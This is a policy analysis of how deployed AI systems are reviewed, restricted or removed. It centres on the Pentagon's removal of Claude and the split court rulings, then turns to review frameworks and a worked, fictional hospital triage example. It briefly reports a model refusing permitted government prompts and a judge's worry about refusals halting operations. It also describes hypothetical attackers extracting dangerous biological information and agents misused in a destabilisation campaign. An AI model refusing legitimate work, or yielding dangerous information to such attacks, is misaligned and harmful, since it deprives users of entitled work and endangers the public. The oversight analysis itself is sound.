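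The available evidence consists of personal impressions, which conflict. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison is little evidence of which model is better.

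Kahn and Saunders made their predictions on the record, but most of the detail about workflows, delays and lost tools comes from people who spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to speak publicly. Several of them preferred Claude and may have exaggerated the difficulty of giving it up. The claims of success come from the Pentagon. The court records are much more reliable, but they mostly cover the dispute rather than the migration.

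### Why the two rulings can both stand

Hegseth had used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier. Their definitions are similar but not identical, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
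| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won, 2–1, on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary plotting sabotage. She also found that Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures, although the law required him to say which ones he had considered and why they would not work.

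Lin also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied partly on the timing of the orders, which came the day after Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's demand. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement. The Pentagon's only written analysis of the risk was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the public orders. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was increasingly hostile in the press. The government had also kept negotiating with the company, and later discussed working with it on its new Mythos model, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

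Her other constitutional finding was that the government gave Anthropic no proper notice or chance to respond. Michael had warned in his memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. According to undisputed evidence, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake, but it learned the basis for the designation only after it sued.

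The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the supplier's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports. The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

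The majority also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The California record includes a refusal from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it rejected some prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode is evidence that trained-in limits can hinder users, but it doesn't show that Claude Gov would have failed in combat.

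On the constitutional questions, the majority said the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she argued that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat.

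The two laws are worded differently, which explains why Anthropic could be a supply chain risk under one and not the other. The wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, since both applied the First Amendment to many of the same events. Both rulings can stand because neither court has authority over the other and they reviewed different orders. Lin's judgment covers the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling covers the separate designation, which still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* therefore advises contractors to treat the exclusion as binding.

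Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling could reach every government contractor, as The Vanguard USA reports in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request and that the government opposed it on 18 November. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

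Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not return to Claude. Lin's March order expressly stated that it did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon now has workflows that run on other companies' models. Returning to Claude would require another migration, with new reviews and more retraining. Like the earlier decision to use Claude, the decision to remove it is therefore becoming harder to reverse.

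### How far the removal can be generalised

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is good evidence against the claim that a system is too embedded to remove. Many users preferred Claude, Maven relied on it, and the government had used it to support operations against Iran. Anthropic could not switch it off, as it had done with Fable 5, so the Pentagon and its contractors had to find and remove it themselves.

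Few organisations could remove an embedded model the way the Pentagon did. The president and the defence secretary had both publicly ordered the removal, and one official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Several large rivals wanted the contracts. The Pentagon also replaced one language model with others and kept using AI for the same kinds of work, which is much easier than returning the work to people. The British Post Office, by contrast, spent years trying to replace its Horizon accounting system and was still using it in 2025.

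Claude's role may also have made it easier to remove than the word "embedded" suggests. If Kahn is right that it mostly summarised information and took no action by itself, people could keep working without it, though more slowly. That would not be true of a system that controlled equipment or ran a service without staff who knew how to take over.

Michael drew a different lesson, that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, whoever made it. His argument is sound even if the government treated Anthropic badly. If a second model had already been approved for classified work, the Pentagon could have avoided some of the rush.

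### Review as retaliation

The Pentagon did not remove Claude for failing a test. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic said government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over restrictions, and the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from the company before 2 March.

However, a buyer can also have good reason to reopen a deployment decision because of what the supplier allows it to do with the product, however well the product performs. If the Pentagon wants a model for autonomous weapons, a model whose terms forbid that use is unsuitable, even if it summarises intelligence well. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. If the Pentagon had only let the contract end and moved its work elsewhere, the removal would have been an ordinary replacement.

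The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the measures that went beyond removing Claude from military systems. Fear that Claude might refuse an order in battle could explain that removal, but not why the agency that oversees federal housing finance also had to stop using it, or why a defence contractor could not use it in a business unrelated to defence. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

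The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves open whether the exclusion from military work was retaliation. But Hegseth threatened the designation to make Anthropic accept his terms, which shows that a power to end a deployment can also serve as a bargaining threat. A supplier facing that threat may give in even if a court would later overturn the order, because it could lose customers long before the judgment.

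Notice and written reasons offer some protection against this misuse, but the two courts disagreed about how much they matter. Lin treated the missing steps as serious because Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about its technology. According to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit majority considered the procedural shortfalls harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed the secretary's decision. Under that reasoning, a supplier has the least protection when an official has already made up his mind.

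Retaliation could also make other deployment decisions harder to review. Anthropic had told its customer that Claude was not reliable enough for a particular use, which anyone approving such a use would need to know. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A supplier that expects to lose its government business for publicly stating its model's limits has a strong reason to keep quiet about them.

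## Procedures for reviewing a system in use

A review is harder to use as a threat if the parties agreed beforehand what would start one, who would decide it and how the supplier could respond. Several groups have published procedures meant to settle these points. Most are checklists or proposals, and there is hardly any public evidence that anyone has tested them on a running system.

### Would the agency approve it today?

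The most complete procedure is for American police departments, courts, prisons and community groups. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework*, released by the think tank's task force in March 2026, tells agencies to reassess substantial-risk systems every year and other systems before renewing the contract. Agencies should also start a full reassessment immediately after a major update, a new use, poor performance, a new concern about people's rights, or the arrival of a better alternative. The last trigger is unusual. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives authorities no power to reopen a deployment because a better alternative has become available.

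Many agencies bought their systems without any such assessment. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Guidance for Deployed AI Systems*, an appendix to the framework, explains how to carry one out retroactively. Agencies begin with systems that influence detention, sentencing or release, that monitor individuals, or that have already led to complaints, errors or lawsuits. Routine administrative tools can wait. For each system, the agency then:

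1. writes down the problem it bought the system to solve, and checks that it has the staff to manage the system;
2. classifies the system's risks and benefits as if seeing it for the first time, and answers the question "If this system were proposed today, would you approve it?";
3. compares the contract with the Council's recommended terms;
4. lists the safeguards that are missing.

There are four possible results:

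| Result | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| The system passes with its current safeguards | Record the findings and keep monitoring |
| It passes but needs more safeguards | Set a timetable for adding them, and amend the contract if necessary |
| The agency would generally avoid it if someone proposed it today | Move to an alternative; if there is none, add every possible safeguard, and renew the contract only after senior leaders have reviewed it |
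| It is a prohibited kind of system | Stop using it and plan how to do its work |

Asking whether the system would be approved today is useful because it draws reviewers' attention away from the money already spent, as Arkes and Blumer's airline experiment suggests.

The third result is the procedure's weak point, because an agency can keep a system it would not approve for as long as it finds no alternative, and the agency itself decides how hard to look. A deadline for the search would help. The framework also requires comparing a system with current practice, which after five years is the system itself. An agency that no longer has its error rates from before the system would have to measure how well its staff do without it.

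The Council on Criminal Justice's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists three case studies that apply the framework to police report-writing, prison classification and public defenders' use of general AI tools, but the uses are hypothetical. There seems to be no published account of a real agency carrying out a retroactive assessment. Many agencies may struggle to do one because the framework calls for a team with legal, technical, operational and community members, and Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* says most agencies will not have the capacity to assemble one. The Council raises the possibility of shared review bodies for states or regions, but leaves it for future work.

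### NIST's guidance on deactivation

NIST's *Manage*, part of a voluntary playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives shorter advice to organisations of any kind. It covers bypassing a system (which NIST calls superseding it), disengaging it, and deactivating it for good. An organisation may need to do one of these if:

- the system reaches the end of its life;
- its risks exceed the level the organisation has decided to tolerate;
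- the organisation lacks the capacity to reduce the risks;
- the available remedies would not satisfy the law or accepted standards;
- monitoring reveals an impending risk that nobody can fix in time.

NIST recommends that organisations set thresholds for these decisions in advance and plan backups. After a shutdown, it recommends that they preserve the evidence for investigators and courts, look for the root cause, and check each component against set criteria before bringing it back.

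The guidance on deactivation gives no thresholds and does not specify who should decide. That is understandable in advice meant for both banks and hospitals, but an organisation with a very high tolerance for risk could follow it and never switch anything off. Other parts of the document cover whether a system achieves its purpose and whether a method without AI would do, so an organisation that reads only the part on deactivation may never ask whether it still needs the system.

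NIST does not describe any trial of the procedure. It is also revising the framework behind the playbook and will update the playbook afterwards, so anyone who copies the current text into their own rules will probably have to change those rules later.

### Corrections by the developer

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, wrote for companies that offer powerful models as a hosted service. They wanted developers to have more choices than leaving a model alone or shutting it down, and described five kinds of correction:

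- restricting users, by blocking some or by serving only those on an approved list;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- restricting what it can do, for example by filtering its answers or stopping customers from training it further;
- prohibiting certain uses;
- shutting it down, perhaps until an independent review approves its return.

Two invented scenarios show how a developer might choose between restricting a system and withdrawing it. In the first, a company lets customers send more requests per hour, and some of them build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on an approved list. In the second, attackers learn to get dangerous biological information out of a model. The developer considers limiting access to approved customers, but the attackers could break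 into those customers' accounts, so the developer withdraws the model completely.

A developer has to prepare in order to restrict or withdraw a model quickly. O'Brien and colleagues recommended setting triggers, deciding who has authority, arranging fallbacks with customers and including the right to restrict a model in contracts. They expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more customers depended on them. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either.

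Developers have adopted parts of this since 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that every policy it studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. As a model approaches a threshold, the policies call for stronger protection of its weights and safeguards on its use. These thresholds resemble the triggers in the 2023 framework, but they depend on what a model can do, and a deployed model can cause harm without gaining a new ability. A Frontier Model Forum report on current safeguards lists making them harder to circumvent as remaining work.

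Some of the individual corrections have also been tried in practice. Mythos 5 came back first for an approved list of organisations, and Fable 5 came back with an extra filter. But there is no sign that either decision followed the 2023 framework, which leaves most decisions to the company that earns money from the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024), a later summary, suggested that governments could require developers to keep control over access and share their response plans. None of this works for published weights, as the original paper acknowledged.

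### Replacing one model with another

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted a proposal for military systems that could exchange one model for another. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a supplier can shape military decisions through the uses it refuses, the updates it makes and the possibility that it will withdraw. They would let commercial models analyse data but keep everything around the models under the state's control:

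1. Government software records where the data came from and chooses a model.
2. The model returns its analysis in a standard format and cannot act on it.
3. Government rules determine whether staff may use the analysis and whether a more senior person must see it.
4. An authorised person decides what to do.
5. A log records the model's version, the prompt and the decision, so that staff can investigate or roll back.

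Because the format is standard, other software need not change when the model does. Wei and Shu also want a reduced way of working for when no suitable model is available. Before buying, the armed forces would ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

This is a useful question for any buyer, but the design solves less than it seems to. Two models can return answers in the same format and still interpret a prompt differently, so staff would have to test each replacement. The state may also come to depend on whoever builds the software around the models, as the Pentagon depends on Palantir for Maven. The paper treats a supplier's limits mainly as a threat to the state's authority, but a limit can also be a warning that the model is unreliable for a particular use.

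Nobody appears to have tried the design. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and keep the proprietary details secret, which makes it hard for anyone else to test. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other models, but there is no sign that it used this design.

### A hospital network approves a triage model

The following example combines parts of these procedures. The hospital network, its supplier and all the figures are fictional. The yearly review and several contract terms come from the Council's framework for criminal justice, and nobody has shown that they suit hospitals.

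The network has five emergency departments, which see 200,000 patients a year. About 4,000 are critical, meaning they turn out to need intensive care, emergency surgery or resuscitation within a day. Nurses have been using a paper checklist to decide who sees a doctor first. The new model suggests a priority for each patient, and the nurse can overrule it. A critical patient counts as missed if the nurse ultimately gives them a low priority.

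When the board approves the model, it writes down the following:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help nurses to recognise critical patients |
| Evidence | With the checklist, nurses missed 7% of critical patients; in a six-month pilot of the model, they missed 5% |
| Expiry | 31 December, after one year, unless the board renews the approval |
| First trigger | Nurses miss more than 70 of the roughly 1,000 critical patients in a quarter |
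| Second trigger | Nurses miss more than 20 of the roughly 200 critical patients in a half-year who need an interpreter |
| Reviewer | An emergency doctor from another network, who had no part in the approval and can suspend the model for up to 90 days |
| Fallback | The checklist, with extra nurses on call, at $200,000 a year |
| Exit terms | The network can leave at two months' notice, or at once if the supplier is at fault |
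| Notice and hearing | The supplier gets the figures within one working day and a hearing within two weeks |
| Return | An updated model must pass a test on past patients and four weeks of silent running |
| Repair | Doctors review the case of every patient missed during a fault |

The first trigger is 7 per cent because at that rate the checklist would do as well as the system. The network counts over a quarter to avoid false alarms. If the true rate stays at 5 per cent, a quarterly count will exceed 70 by chance less than once in 100 quarters. A monthly limit of 7 per cent would give a false alarm in about one month in 20, so the chance of at least one in a year would be more than 40 per cent. The quarterly count would still detect a rise to 8 per cent about 87 per cent of the time.

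The reviewer comes from outside because newcomers seem more willing to admit failure, although experiments on changing the decision-maker had mixed results. Outsiders can also be reluctant to waste money already spent, so the network omits that amount from the reviewer's papers.

Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, would add the questions of who can override the system and how the institution will pay for it after the pilot. They based their checklist on two AI projects in a large public school system, both of which worked technically but stalled because the institution was not ready. The checklist covers the decision to deploy, and they did not test it on later reviews.

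The contract follows the Council in requiring notice of every change and letting the network audit the supplier, refuse updates that alter the risk, and leave without proving fault. The licence costs $600,000 a year, so two months' notice costs $100,000. The network adds a requirement that the supplier hand over the logs when the contract ends, because it may need them to trace past errors.

### The first trigger fires

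Nurses miss 51 critical patients in the first quarter and 48 in the second. On 1 July, two of the hospitals install new records software. On 8 October the network gets the third quarter's figures:

| Hospitals | Critical patients | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the new software | 400 | 54 | 13.5% |
| Other three | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% |

The total is above 70, so the reviewer has to act. On 9 October she suspends the model at the two hospitals. She lets the other three keep it because their nurses have been missing 5 per cent, and returning to the checklist would probably make that worse.

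Suspending only part of the system also helps answer the objection that staff and suppliers need stability. Unless the supplier caused the fault, the network keeps paying it $20,000 a month for the two hospitals. A supplier that knows the triggers and the cost of losing the contract can set its price accordingly, but it may charge more or decide not to bid. The return of the 737 MAX shows that a suspension can be orderly, but not how such terms would affect the price or supply of AI systems.

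Nurses at the two hospitals go back to the checklist the same evening. They can do this because on one shift in ten they fill it in before they see the model's suggestion. Filling it in takes two minutes for each of 20,000 patients a year, or about 667 hours, which costs $40,000 at $60 an hour. Keeping extra nurses on call costs $140,000, and two rehearsals cost $20,000.

That is a lot of money for a fallback the network hopes never to use. At the two hospitals, the checklist would have missed about 28 of the 400 patients instead of the model's 54. If the network had no fallback and needed six months to hire and train people, the faulty model would miss about 52 patients whom the checklist would have caught. If such a fault happens once in five years, the network pays $1 million to catch those 52, or about $19,000 each. If it happens once in 50 years, the cost is about $192,000 each, and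 the network might do better to spend the money on more doctors, so the objection is sometimes right. The calculation uses invented figures, and real costs are hard to find. The best evidence for paying for a fallback is what happens without one, as when Arkansas had to train human assessors in a hurry.

### The supplier's hearing

At the hearing on 21 October, the supplier presents tests that show no loss of accuracy. The results are correct, but the tests use notes in the old format. The new software records breathing problems in a separate field, which the model does not read. The model has not changed, so a rule that required a review only after a model update would not have covered this fault.

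The reviewer found the problem in the hospitals' own records of who needed urgent treatment, without the supplier's data, but she needed the supplier's engineers to explain it. The Horizon scandal is strong evidence that people who depend on a supplier's records can be unable to prove a fault. Collecting independent results is a sensible remedy, but it is less well tested. The Fable 5 case showed that it suits hospitals better than regulators of frontier models.

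The hospital network could have found the fault much earlier. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require frontier developers to write down the claims behind their judgement that a model is safe for national security, and to tell the government within 24 hours about anything that weakened one of those claims. If the network had recorded that its model depends on the format of the notes, the new software would have triggered a review on 1 July. The main difficulty with the proposed regime is likely to be that people leave out assumptions they don't know they are making.

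A board might also use a power to suspend for other purposes, such as threatening the contract of a supplier whose public statements it dislikes, much as the defence secretary threatened Anthropic. Fixed triggers, a hearing and written reasons make a pretext easier to expose. But the right to leave without proving fault, which protects the network from lock-in, also lets a hostile board end the contract without giving a reason. The evidence that hearings offer protection is also limited, since the two courts in Anthropic's case disagreed about whether an earlier hearing would have mattered.

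Executives who like the model could abuse the process in the opposite direction by raising the first trigger to 90 patients. The network therefore allows changes to the triggers only when the approval is up for renewal. This rule copies the confirmatory trials for drugs and offers modest protection, as the FDA's approval of Elevidys showed.

### Return, repair and renewal

The supplier updates the model to read the new field. To return to use, the model must miss no more than 24 of the 400 critical patients from the third quarter, and it misses 21. It then runs for four weeks without showing its suggestions to the nurses, and misses 7 of 123 new critical patients. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a true miss rate of 10 per cent would do at least as well about one time in 15. The reviewer lets the model return on 21 December, on condition that the two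 hospitals check its figures every month.

Between 1 July and the suspension, the two hospitals missed 59 of about 435 critical patients. At the usual miss rate of 5 per cent they would have missed about 22, so the fault probably accounts for the other 37, but nobody can tell which ones. Doctors therefore review all 59 cases, and the network informs the patients or their families. It pays compensation wherever the delay caused harm, without requiring proof that the model caused the delay. Staff also correct the priorities in the patients' files so that the supplier does not train its next version on the wrong ones.

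The approval expires on 31 December. The board could easily renew it, since the model works again and everyone is used to it. Laws and agencies are also usually renewed when they reach their expiry dates. To make the decision less automatic, the board must compare the model with the checklist again, using the shifts on which nurses completed the checklist first. Of 400 critical patients on those shifts, the checklist would have missed 24, or 6 per cent. At approval, the board expected the model to catch 80 more patients a year than the checklist, but the new estimate is 40. The network pays $800,000 a year for the model, including the fallback, so each extra patient caught costs $20,000 instead of $10,000.

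With only 400 patients, the checklist's true rate could be from about 4 to 9 per cent, so the board can't be sure that the model is better. It renews the approval for six months, doubles the number of shifts with the checklist, and makes any change to the records software a new trigger for review. Another board might have renewed for a full year on the same figures. The support for setting minimum targets in advance comes mainly from Simonson and Staw's 1992 experiment. None of the procedures described here comes with evidence that a fresh comparison makes boards more willing to stop using a system.
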